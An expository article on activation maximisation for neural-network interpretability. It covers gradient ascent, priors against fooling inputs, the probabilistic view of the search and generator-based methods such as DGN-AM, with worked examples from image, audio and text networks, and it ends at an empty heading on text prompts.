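# Activation maximisation across images, audio and text

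## What is activation maximisation, and what would make it independent of the input domain?

Activation maximisation is a technique for finding out what a part of a trained neural network detects. A researcher picks the part, called the target, and starts from an arbitrary input, usually random noise. A computer then changes that input in small steps until the target responds as strongly as possible, and a person looks at, listens to or reads the result. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and tried it on small grey-scale images. Others call it feature visualisation or, for language models, dreaming. Researchers developed it on image classifiers and only later tried it on networks that take sound or text. How far it is the same technique across these kinds of input, or modalities, depends on which part of the technique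 one compares.

### Networks, neurons and targets

A neural network turns one set of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple nonlinear function to them and passes the results on. A neuron, or unit, computes each of these results, and the value it produces for a particular input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are useful. In a pretrained network the weights are fixed, and anyone with the file can inspect them. Convolutional networks, a common type for images, apply the same small detector at every position in the picture, so researchers often treat the whole grid of its responses, called a channel or feature map, as one target for maximisation.

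The last layer of a classifier has a unit for each class, and the unit's raw value is its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe a logit as the evidence for a class. They warn that a search that maximises the probability instead can raise the probability of "dog" by suppressing every other class, without adding anything doglike to the image, because probabilities add up to one. But an image made to excite the "hartebeest" logit will probably excite "impala" as well, because the two animals look alike, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Language models also have logits, one for each word piece that could come next.

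Neurons inside the network carry no labels, and many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and so spreads each feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that tries to undo this. As Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, set it out, the autoencoder takes a layer's activations h and computes

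f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of f at zero. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h. Each entry of f is an SAE feature, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations. On the speech models Whisper and HuBERT, with about 50 features active at a time, Aparin and colleagues found some that respond to laughter and some to whispering. An SAE feature can serve as a target just as a neuron can: *SALVE* (2025) describes optimising the pixels of a random image until a chosen SAE feature of an image network responds strongly.

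The question of what excites a unit comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. Artificial networks are easier to study, and the answers can be useful in practice. Nguyen and colleagues describe how researchers synthesised images to make a captioning network output a description of a bird sitting on a branch, but the images showed branches with no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph and found that the network's caption still included a bird. This independently confirmed the fault that the synthetic images had suggested.

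### The objective and the search

Write a(x) for the activation of the target when the network receives the input x. Activation maximisation looks for

x* = argmax a(x),

the input at which a is largest. Nobody can try every input, so the usual method is gradient ascent. The gradient of a lists, for every number in the input, how fast the activation would rise if that number rose a little. The computer moves the whole input a short way in that direction and repeats:

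xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ.

Here ε is the step size. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes this gradient, but each step changes the input instead of the weights. The loop ends when the activation passes a chosen threshold or after a set number of steps. It finds a peak near the starting input, which may not be the highest one.

Erhan and colleagues added the condition that the input keep a fixed length, ‖x‖ = ρ. Without it, a search could often raise the activation just by making every number bigger. With it, the best input for a first-layer unit can be found by formula, without any search, though this isn't true of deeper units. A first-layer unit computes w·x + b before its nonlinear function, and this value is largest when x points the same way as the weights w. The best input is therefore x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's own weights scaled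 to length ρ.

To see what deeper units detect, Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They began from random grey values and followed the gradient to increase a unit's activation, rescaling the image after every step to the average vector length of a real example. They stopped once the activation had nearly stopped rising. Nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised them because a unit in the third layer is a complicated function that could well have many peaks. On 20 × 20 patches, the results no longer agreed. They suspected that larger patches are more complex data. If so, the method's consistency depended on its inputs.

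In the same report, Erhan and colleagues say the technique applies to any network whose gradients one can compute, but they also assume inputs that "can be displayed and are meaningful for humans". A speech or text network may meet the mathematical condition and still produce something that no one can interpret.

### Searching a dataset instead

Dataset search is a much simpler way to learn what excites a target: run the network over a large collection of real inputs and keep those with the highest activations. Erhan and colleagues considered this method but went further because it leaves the researcher to decide how many examples to keep, work out what they have in common, and guess which part of each one matters. For example, Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, which leaves open whether the bird or the branch is responsible. They add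 that the usual display of the top nine images may show only one of several things the unit responds to, and that the most revealing input may not be in the collection.

Synthesis can find such inputs. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." Their search turned up the misspelling "exmaple" and showed that running the two phrases together activates the neuron more than either alone. Only a very large sample of ordinary text would contain many prompts of that sort. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model of brain responses. There, an optimised stimulus activated the target for the brain's face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. That comparison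 rests on one photograph, and the paper warns against concluding that the model takes the stimulus for a face in any everyday sense.

Thompson and colleagues point out that the computation needed for synthesis grows in proportion to the number of targets, whereas one pass over a dataset serves thousands of targets at once. Synthesis therefore takes less computation for a handful of neurons but more for a survey of a whole network.

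Unlike synthetic examples, real ones are inputs of the sort the network actually receives. They also vary in how strongly they excite a unit. Olah and colleagues observe that one can look at examples that excite it weakly or moderately, whereas optimisation generally yields a single extreme. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) raise the concern that a pattern that brings a unit to 70% of its maximum may never appear in a maximised image. But dataset search is also biased, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. When a researcher keeps every example that activates a unit above a cut-off, many of them lie just above it, and a small change in the cut-off can swap them for others. Their direct comparison of cut-offs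 uses an artificial two-dimensional distribution, so it is less clear how badly this distorts a search through real photographs.

Olah and colleagues make a stronger claim for synthesis, that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds only to a bird, for example, adding the branch it sits on would not raise the activation. Tests with people have given this claim little support. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants predicted how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. Those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time, and those who saw other kinds of reference image, including real photographs, did about as well. Borowski and colleagues set an easier task, in which participants chose which of two photographs would excite a feature map. They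 scored 82% after studying synthetic images and 92% after studying real ones, against 50% for guessing. Because the test used only photographs as questions, it didn't measure whether synthetic images reveal what lies outside the data. It does suggest that for ordinary inputs the simpler method of showing real images works better.

Dataset search also works across modalities almost unchanged. It needs a collection of examples and a way to rank them, and Aparin and colleagues used it on recordings much as others use it on photographs. Activation maximisation has to construct its input, so the form in which the network receives that input matters much more.

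### Pixels, waveforms and tokens

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers. The classifier CaffeNet takes images of 227 × 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers. Slightly raising or lowering any of them still produces an image.

Some audio networks, such as HuBERT, take a waveform as input, which is a long list of pressure measurements. Others take a mel spectrogram computed from the waveform, which shows sound energy over time and across frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch. The system in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (Mishra, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) converts 1.6 seconds of music, at 22,050 measurements a second, into a mel spectrogram of 115 time steps by 80 frequency bands.

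A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed list, and the model looks up a learned row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Although embeddings are continuous, tokens are discrete, so no token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". This makes plain gradient ascent difficult to use on text.

### Five parts that can carry over or fail

Zhou and colleagues sort methods for explaining image networks by what they study, how they constrain the answer, and how they produce examples. Comparing modalities requires a slightly finer division. Activation maximisation consists of an objective, a search method, a prior, a group of settings and a person's reading of the result. One part can be domain-independent when another is not, so calling the method "domain-independent" means little unless you say which part you mean.

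The objective is the part of activation maximisation most likely to be independent of the input domain. Mishra and colleagues, who set out to test whether the method works outside computer vision, define the response to be maximised as any differentiable function of the network's neuron activations, with no reference to the type of input. They maximised the output unit of a network that detects singing. They used the unit's value before conversion to a probability, because the probability reached 0 or 1 within a few steps and left the search with almost no gradient. For text, Thompson and colleagues used a related quantity, the logit of a chosen next token minus the highest logit among the other tokens.

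Gradient ascent needs an input that can change by small amounts and remain valid, which is true of pixels and spectrogram values but not of tokens. One could still call the search domain-independent in a looser sense if another method could maximise the same objective on text, but that would describe the search's goal rather than its method.

A prior steers the search towards inputs that resemble real ones. Without it, the search tends to end in a fooling input, which excites the target but means nothing to a person. Priors range from a rule against sharp differences between neighbouring pixels to a generator, a network trained to produce realistic examples. The idea of using a prior can carry over to a new domain even though a particular prior may not. Mishra and colleagues say that their spectrogram generator can be used with other classifiers that take the same kind of input, without further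 training. This makes it independent of the classifier but not of the domain, since it would be useless for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues caution that even among image networks, a prior may favour one network or dataset over another.

The settings include the step size, the weight given to the prior and the stopping point. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of their images. Mishra and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings on one audio network, and the worst produced spectrograms with peak energies about ten times those of real recordings. Since image networks of different depths already need different settings, the same numbers are unlikely to work for sound, though the same procedure for choosing them might. Some settings don't apply to text at all. For example, a search that swaps whole tokens has no step size, and its user must instead decide how many replacement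 tokens to consider at each position.

How much a person can learn from the result can depend on the modality. People need no training to recognise a dog's snout in a synthetic image, though they may be wrong about what the unit detects. Few people can read a spectrogram by eye, and turning a mel spectrogram back into sound takes an additional step, because it keeps the energy of each band but drops part of the information in the waveform. Anyone literate can read a string of tokens, but they may not know which words produced the response. A search could therefore achieve a high activation in all three modalities, and people could still learn much less from the result in one than in another.

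## Why does maximising an activation need a prior?

A search that follows only the gradient of the activation tends to end in noise. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate this on CaffeNet, a version of the image classifier AlexNet. They start with a random image and change it to increase the activation of the output unit for "bell pepper". The unit becomes highly active and CaffeNet classifies the image as a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained static. The search has still met its objective, because argmax a(x) does not require x to look like anything.

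### Fooling inputs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured how confidently a classifier can label such images. They used an AlexNet trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Starting from the average training image plus a little noise, they followed the gradient of a class's probability until that probability reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable, yet the network's confidence in them was well above its median of 60.3% on ImageNet's validation photographs.

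The effect also occurs without gradients. The same researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps those that score highest. When it altered each pixel independently, it reached 99% confidence for only 45 classes in 20,000 rounds. They then had it evolve small networks that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Median confidence rose to 88% in 5,000 rounds, but people still couldn't say what most of the images showed. So a search has to produce images with the kind of order found in photographs, not just any order.

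Fooling images carry some information about the network. The evolved starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball had red stitching on white. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of the evolved images, although both were at least 99% confident about only 6% of them. Evidently, some of the patterns that activate the target are ones that networks tend to learn from this dataset. But a person can seldom pick out these patterns without already knowing the class.

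### Why a large input space holds so many of them

A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each class y given an image x, but not p(x), the probability that such an image would occur. It has to divide the whole input space among its classes, including regions far from any training image. The leading hypothesis in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* is that the region a class receives is much larger than the area its real examples occupy. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, describe networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them.

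The number of input values also matters. CaffeNet takes about 155,000. If a tiny change to each raised the target's logit by 0.0001, together they would raise it by 15.5. If the other logits stayed the same, the target class's probability could rise from one in a thousand to over 99.9%. Each change could be too small to see, and the changes wouldn't have to form a shape.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many independent directions these inputs span. They started from many images of uniform noise and ran gradient ascent on each, without a prior, until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. They then measured the spread of the results with the participation ratio,

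d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²,

where each λⱼ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction, and equals the number of input values if the variation is the same in every direction. For small colour images with 3,072 values, a standard network gave about 3,060, whereas photographs of one class gave about 10. For ImageNet-sized images with 150,528 values, the figures were over 130,000 and roughly 20. If each direction offered only two settings, 10 directions would allow about a thousand images, and 3,060 directions would allow a number of images more than 900 digits long.

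Part of the dimension measured in these estimates must come from the starting points, because the samples begin as uniform noise, which already varies in every direction, and in standard networks the search moves them only a short way. The finding is still relevant to ordinary activation maximisation, which also starts from noise. Nearly every noise image is close to one that the network classifies confidently, and the search reaches that image long before anything like a pepper has formed.

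The network also matters. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 classifiers and found that those more resistant to small adversarial changes to an image had lower-dimensional regions. In one of the most resistant, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable without any prior, and the participation ratios for these classes were between 80 and 140. They think that language models have the same problem, with a vast number of meaningless token sequences that make a given next token likely, but they measured only image networks.

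A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives another reason to think the problem isn't specific to images. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z). Such a network is piecewise linear, so a single linear formula describes it beyond some distance from the origin in any fixed direction. Along almost any direction, the gap between the largest logit and the others then keeps growing with distance, and the top class's probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a limited range.

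One remedy is an extra class for inputs that belong nowhere else. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class prevents this growth in confidence. Within the normal pixel range, results have been mixed. In the 2014 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues retrained a handwritten-digit network fourteen times with its own fooling images as an eleventh class, but an evolutionary algorithm still produced new fooling images, usually with a median confidence above 97%. For ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the fooling class, because they came from the same kind of image generator as the fooling images and the network had learned to detect that generator's style.

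### Hand-designed priors

The usual remedy leaves the network alone and changes the objective to

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)],

where the penalty R is large for inputs unlike real ones. Each step then climbs the activation and descends the penalty:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − ε₂ · ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ.

Alternatively, an operator r, such as a slight blur, can clean up the image at every step, giving xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + ε₁ · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ. This form is more flexible because r need not have a gradient.

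In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used an intensity penalty, R(x) = λ‖x‖², which is λ times the sum of the squared pixel values. They subtracted the average training image from their images, so the penalty favours pixels close to their average. It is calculated separately for each pixel and then added up, so faint static and a soft shape with the same total receive the same penalty. The resulting images had recognisable parts, such as dog faces and cup handles. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the method in 2014, shrinking the pixel values by 1% at each step, the network's average confidence was still 98.6%.

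Blurring favours images in which neighbouring pixels are alike. A blur at every step gradually removes fine static unless the gradient keeps rebuilding it, but it also softens the edges of real objects. In the 2014 experiments, a setting with slightly stronger blur and smaller gradient steps made some images clearer, but many classes never reached 99% confidence. A prior can therefore reduce the peak activation without anything having gone wrong in the search.

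Total variation adds up the differences between adjacent pixels:

R(x) = Σ ( |x(u, v+1) − x(u, v)| + |x(u+1, v) − x(u, v)| ).

A total variation prior assumes that an image consists of smooth areas with a limited amount of edge between them. If brightness rises by 10 across a row of pixels, the total variation is 10 whether the rise happens in one jump or in ten steps of 1, so the prior doesn't favour blurring a sharp edge. A penalty on squared differences would be 100 for the jump and 10 for the ten steps, so it would blur the edge.

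Jitter shifts the image by a random amount before each step. This builds in the assumption that moving an object a few pixels doesn't change what it is. Static that excites the target only when exactly aligned with the network's detectors loses its effect after a shift, while larger shapes survive. When Mahendran and Vedaldi added jitter to a search on AlexNet's "tree frog" unit, the structures became larger and crisper. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) combines jitter, small rotations and total variation for networks that outline tumours in brain scans. Those assumptions carried over from photographs to medical images, which are also grids of pixels in which neighbours tend to have similar values.

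All four priors are local, so an image for "bell pepper" made with them may contain several scattered pieces of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reduces such duplicates by confining part of the search to the centre of the image, on the assumption that photographs have one central subject. Removing duplicates makes the picture more natural, but it may also conceal that the network responds to parts more than to wholes. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, deleting extra copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the network's confidence a little, so the repetition did excite the target.

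### The same search as sampling

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, put these methods into one probabilistic framework. The joint probability of an image x and a class y factorises as

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x).

The classifier supplies p(y|x), and p(x) is the prior. Fix the class at y_c, say "bell pepper". Bayes' rule gives p(x|y_c) = p(x) p(y_c|x) / p(y_c), the distribution of images that are both realistic and classified as peppers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y_c) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on x:

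∇ log p(x|y_c) = ∇ log p(y_c|x) + ∇ log p(x).

The Langevin algorithm is a standard way to draw samples from a distribution. It moves x a short way up the gradient of the log-probability and adds random noise, N(0, σ²), at each step. In its exact form the gradient's coefficient is σ²/2, and the algorithm rejects some steps to correct for their finite size. The version in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* accepts every step and gives each term its own coefficient. In the numbering of the 2019 survey, which swaps the first two coefficients of the original, the update is

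xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(y_c|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + N(0, ε₃²).

The ε₁ term raises the target, the ε₂ term moves the image towards a generic realistic one, and the ε₃ term adds noise so that repeated runs don't all settle on the same picture. Earlier methods follow from particular choices of the three:

| Method | ε₁ (activation) | ε₂ (prior) | ε₃ (noise) | Implied p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
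| No prior | 1 | 0 | 0 | Every image is equally likely |
| Intensity penalty | 1 | λ | 0 | Gaussian around the average image |
| Blur or total variation | 1 | above 0 | 0 | Smooth images are likelier |
| Plug & Play, one version | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | Learned from data |

The second row follows from a Gaussian p(x) centred on zero, for which the gradient of log p(x) is −x times a constant. With the constant absorbed into λ, the update becomes xₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)xₜ + ∂log p(y_c|xₜ)/∂xₜ, which shrinks the image a little and then follows the class gradient. More generally, a penalty R corresponds to a prior p(x) proportional to exp(−R(x)). Jitter fits less well because it can't be written as a formula for p(x) and enters only as an operator r.

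The method is a tuned search with a probabilistic motivation. True sampling from p(x|y_c) would need ε₁ and ε₂ to be equal, but in the last row of the table they differ by a factor of 100,000. The researchers separated the coefficients because this worked better. Even so, the small prior term has a visible effect. One test used a trained generator as part of the prior and searched for images of the class "planetarium". Without the small term, the search kept returning the same image. With a small coefficient, it moved between different planetariums, and with a large one, the term overrode the class and the search moved between generic images.

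### Logits, probabilities and logarithms

The derivation also bears on which output to maximise. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit to keep the search from merely suppressing the other classes, and when they tried the probability, the images were poor. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* offers a different explanation for those poor images. Write aᵢ for the target's logit and sᵢ for its softmax probability. Then

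∂sᵢ/∂x = sᵢ · ( ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x ),
∂log sᵢ/∂x = ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x.

The gradients of the probability and its logarithm differ only by the factor sᵢ. At the start of a search among 1,000 classes, sᵢ may be 0.001 or far less, so the probability's gradient almost vanishes. Taking the logarithm removes that factor but keeps the subtraction of the other classes, which helps when the aim is an image that excites "hartebeest" more than "impala". The three-part update also requires the logarithm of the probability, and the researchers report that using it works well.

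A neuron inside the network has no class probability to take the logarithm of. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues apply a softmax across the neuron's layer to produce the probability the equations need. The network itself never computes that probability, and maximising the raw activation remains a reasonable choice.

### What depends on the modality

The derivation depends on images only through p(x), so a distribution over spectrograms could replace the one over photographs without changing the equations. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* calls the approach "modality-agnostic" for this reason, though all its experiments use images. For text, p(x) p(y|x) still defines which inputs to look for, but the three-term step, like plain gradient ascent, gives no direct way to find them.

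### A worked example

A neuron with two inputs shows what a prior does to the answer. Let a(x) = w·x, and take a Gaussian prior centred on zero with covariance S and weight L. The objective is

w·x − (L/2) · xᵀS⁻¹x.

Its gradient is w − L·S⁻¹x, which is zero at

x* = Sw/L.

Let w = (1, 3) and L = 1. If S is the identity matrix, the prior is the same for both components and x* = (1, 3), which is the neuron's weights. If S = diag(4, 0.01), the first component varies widely in real inputs and the second hardly at all, and x* = (4, 0.03). The neuron is the same in both cases, but changing the prior takes the first component of x* from a third of the second to more than 130 times the second.

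The new answer can be more useful. In real inputs, the first component has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 0.1. After multiplying by the weights, the typical changes in activation are 2 and 0.3, so the first component accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on real data. If the second were a kind of static that photographs almost never contain, (1, 3) would be close to a fooling input. But (4, 0.03) is misleading as a picture of the neuron's sensitivities, because it suggests that the neuron barely responds to the second component, when it responds to that one most per unit of change. Reducing L doesn't fix this, because it makes x* longer without changing its direction.

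Correlations can mislead more seriously. Suppose w = (0, 3), so that the neuron responds only to the second component, but the two components have a correlation of 0.95 in real inputs. With the same variances as before, the off-diagonal entries of S are 0.19, and x* = (0.57, 0.03). The first component is now 19 times the second, even though the neuron doesn't respond to it. Similarly, if a neuron detects birds and the prior comes from photographs of birds on branches, the synthetic image will include a branch. Olah and colleagues argued that synthesis leaves out whatever merely accompanies the cause of a response. In this example, that is true if the search maximises only the activation, but not if the prior includes the correlation.

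*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation", a choice about what the image may look like, made before anyone looks at it. A reader can see this choice in the formula for an intensity penalty, but a trained generator has no such formula. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a feature in the image comes from the prior, the network or both.

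## How is it done for image networks with a trained generator?

A hand-designed prior only discourages certain kinds of image, but a trained generator restricts the search to images it can produce. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced one such method, deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). The search changes a short list of numbers, called the code, instead of pixels, and the generator turns each new code into an image for the target network.

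### How the generator learns to draw

Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had already trained suitable generators for another purpose, reconstructing photographs from a classifier's internal activations. The training involves four networks. The encoder E is CaffeNet cut off at a chosen layer, in most of the DGN-AM experiments fc6. This is the sixth of CaffeNet's eight layers and the first in which every neuron receives information from the whole image. It turns a photograph x into a code h = E(x) of 4,096 numbers, and the generator G turns the code back into an image. The comparator C is CaffeNet up to pool5, the stage just before fc6, and it computes features of both the original and the reconstruction. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. E and C stay fixed while G learns to make

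‖G(h) − x‖² + ‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖² − log D(G(h))

as small as possible. The expression adds up the error in the pixels, the error in CaffeNet's features and a penalty that grows when the discriminator identifies the image as synthetic. D trains at the same time to tell the two kinds apart. Pixel error alone favours blurred images, because a blur is a safe average of all the photographs that could have produced nearly the same code. When Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, removed the discriminator's term from a closely related objective, the images did become blurrier.

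### Searching for a code

With the generator finished, DGN-AM looks for

h* = argmax [ a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ ],

where λ is 0.005. From a random starting code, the search repeats four steps:

1. The generator draws x = G(h), and the target network computes a(x).
2. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the target to the pixels and on through the generator to the code, ∂a/∂h = ∂a/∂x · ∂x/∂h.
3. The code moves a short way along this gradient, while the penalty pulls it slightly towards zero.
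4. Any number in the code that has left its usual range returns to the nearest limit.

To find the usual ranges, Nguyen and colleagues ran validation photographs through the encoder. They then kept each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations. The lower limit was zero because fc6 neurons never output negative values. This clipping improved the images substantially, probably because the generator had learned only from the codes of real photographs, so its training didn't determine what it would draw from a code far outside their range.

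The code has about 38 times fewer numbers than the image, but other properties of the code probably matter too. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained on four different CaffeNet layers. Those trained on the convolutional layers conv3 and conv5 produced the same fragments over and over, whereas those trained on fc6 and fc7 produced whole objects, and fc6 worked best. For reconstruction, by contrast, codes from earlier layers work better because they retain more detail. Their explanation is that each number in a convolutional code describes one small area, so the search has to adjust every area with no information about whether the picture contains one robin or four. A number in fc6 can affect the whole picture. They also suggest that convolutional codes may be harder to search because they are longer.

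They chose λ, the step size and the number of steps by trying random combinations and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its target and how recognisable the image was, so they couldn't use high activation to judge whether the search had produced something useful. The quality of the published images is partly due to this selection by eye.

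### How far one generator reached

Training a new generator for every network takes a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tested how well the fc6 generator, trained on ImageNet photographs, worked for other networks. It worked well for an AlexNet that sorts photographs into the 205 kinds of place in the MIT Places dataset, producing images of ballrooms and jail cells, which were absent from its training data. However, AlexNet has almost the same design as CaffeNet, so this test changed the data much more than the architecture.

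The results were less sharp for a network that classifies single frames from UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 human activities. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the network was a heavily modified CaffeNet, and its training images showed people in action, whereas ImageNet mostly shows objects. To test the effect of architecture, they used GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, and ResNet-50, with 50, both trained on ImageNet. Both produced worse images than CaffeNet, and ResNet-50's were worse than GoogLeNet's. This fits the idea that the generator works best for networks like its own encoder. But both networks are also much deeper than CaffeNet, and the gradient may weaken as it passes through so many layers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and finding a prior that works equally well across architectures remained an open problem.

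Hidden units were a harder test, since many of them respond to textures or parts and the generator had learned to generate full photographs. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images for units in all eight layers of a CaffeNet and compared them with results from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, which relied on hand-designed priors. The two methods often indicated the same feature. DGN-AM gave more natural colours and textures but drew the faces of people and animals badly. For hidden units of the places network, Nguyen and colleagues also compared their images with labels that people gave after seeing which regions of real photographs excited each unit. The synthetic images generally agreed with the labels and sometimes added to them. For example, a unit labelled as a detector of television screens also responded to people on television.

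Image quality still varied between target networks. Two CaffeNets trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet reached only 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new photographs, compared with 57.4% for one trained on all of it, and their images were recognisable but worse. During ordinary training, the image for "swimming trunks" at first showed people against a blue ocean and gradually changed to the garment itself at around 300,000 steps. These differences must come from the target network, because the generator was the same throughout.

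### A video network that ignored the order of frames

The most useful finding about a particular network concerned LRCN, which classifies activities in video. LRCN passes each frame through a convolutional network, then combines the frames with a recurrent network, which processes them in sequence and could in principle use their order. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised a 160-frame video for each of its 101 activities. The individual frames looked sensible, but they didn't follow smoothly from each other.

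On its own, a jumpy video is weak evidence about LRCN, because the jumpiness could come from the generator, which draws still images and has learned nothing about motion. Nguyen and colleagues therefore shuffled the frames of a real video, and LRCN's classification hardly changed. This test doesn't use the generator, so it supports the conclusion that LRCN makes little use of frame order. They give no figures, so it is hard to say how general the result is. It resembles the earlier case of the missing bird in the caption.

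### Variety through a prior on the code

DGN-AM tends to produce similar images each time. Its images for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all show a close-up against a green background, although ImageNet's cardoon photographs vary much more. The generated images do resemble the nine photographs that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues got some variety by maximising two units at once. They penalised the difference between the two activations because the easier unit otherwise dominated the search. Combining "American lobster" with "candles" produced images of people eating lobster from a plate.

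*Plug & Play Generative Networks* traces the problem to the prior on the code. DGN-AM's penalty on ‖h‖ corresponds to a Gaussian distribution around zero, which contains no information about which of the 4,096 numbers tend to occur together. The later method learns this from data with a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives an example with random noise added and learns to restore the original. If R(h) is the restored version of a code h, and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

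∂log p(h)/∂h ≈ (R(h) − h)/σ².

The autoencoder moves unusual codes towards more common ones, so its output minus its input points approximately in the direction of increasing probability. This approximation becomes exact for a sufficiently large, well-trained autoencoder as σ approaches zero. The difference supplies the prior's term in the three-part update, so there is no need to calculate p(h) itself.

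Nguyen and colleagues first tried an autoencoder on pixels, but the images grew blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. They then tried one on fc6 codes, which compressed the 4,096 numbers to 500 and expanded them again. The results were much like DGN-AM's, and they suspected that the autoencoder had modelled the codes poorly. Next, they combined the generator G with its own encoder E, so that R(h) = E(G(h)). G turns each code into a realistic image, and E turns that image back into a code. This version moved between different images much faster and produced better ones.

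Adding noise, which was meant to provide variety, mattered less than the framework suggests. The version that produced the best images was trained without noise and used a noise coefficient of only 10⁻¹⁷ during the search. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this version's advantage over DGN-AM to the learned prior on the code, the only difference between the two. An autoencoder trained without noise does not strictly satisfy the conditions for the formula above, so this version's success is more an experimental result than a consequence of the theory.

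As a measure of quality, a separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59.6% of the synthetic images and 76.1% of real ones. Real images were also more varied within a class, scoring 0.10 on a measure of similarity to one another, compared with 0.23 for the synthetic ones. This comparison didn't include DGN-AM, and the claim of greater variety than DGN-AM rests on looking at examples.

Generating varied images for a hidden unit can reveal responses that a single image would not. Nguyen and colleagues took a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that researchers had identified as a face detector. They ran ten searches of 200 steps, discarded the images that activated the unit too weakly and looked at 400 of the rest. These included human faces from different angles, dog faces, masks and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets.

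They also replaced the classifier with an image-captioning network and searched for images that matched a sentence. The method distinguished "red car" from "blue car", but its images of people and giraffes, which aren't among the generator's training classes, were poor. Some of the results were fooling images, which a learned prior makes rarer but doesn't rule out.

### Text prompts as codes

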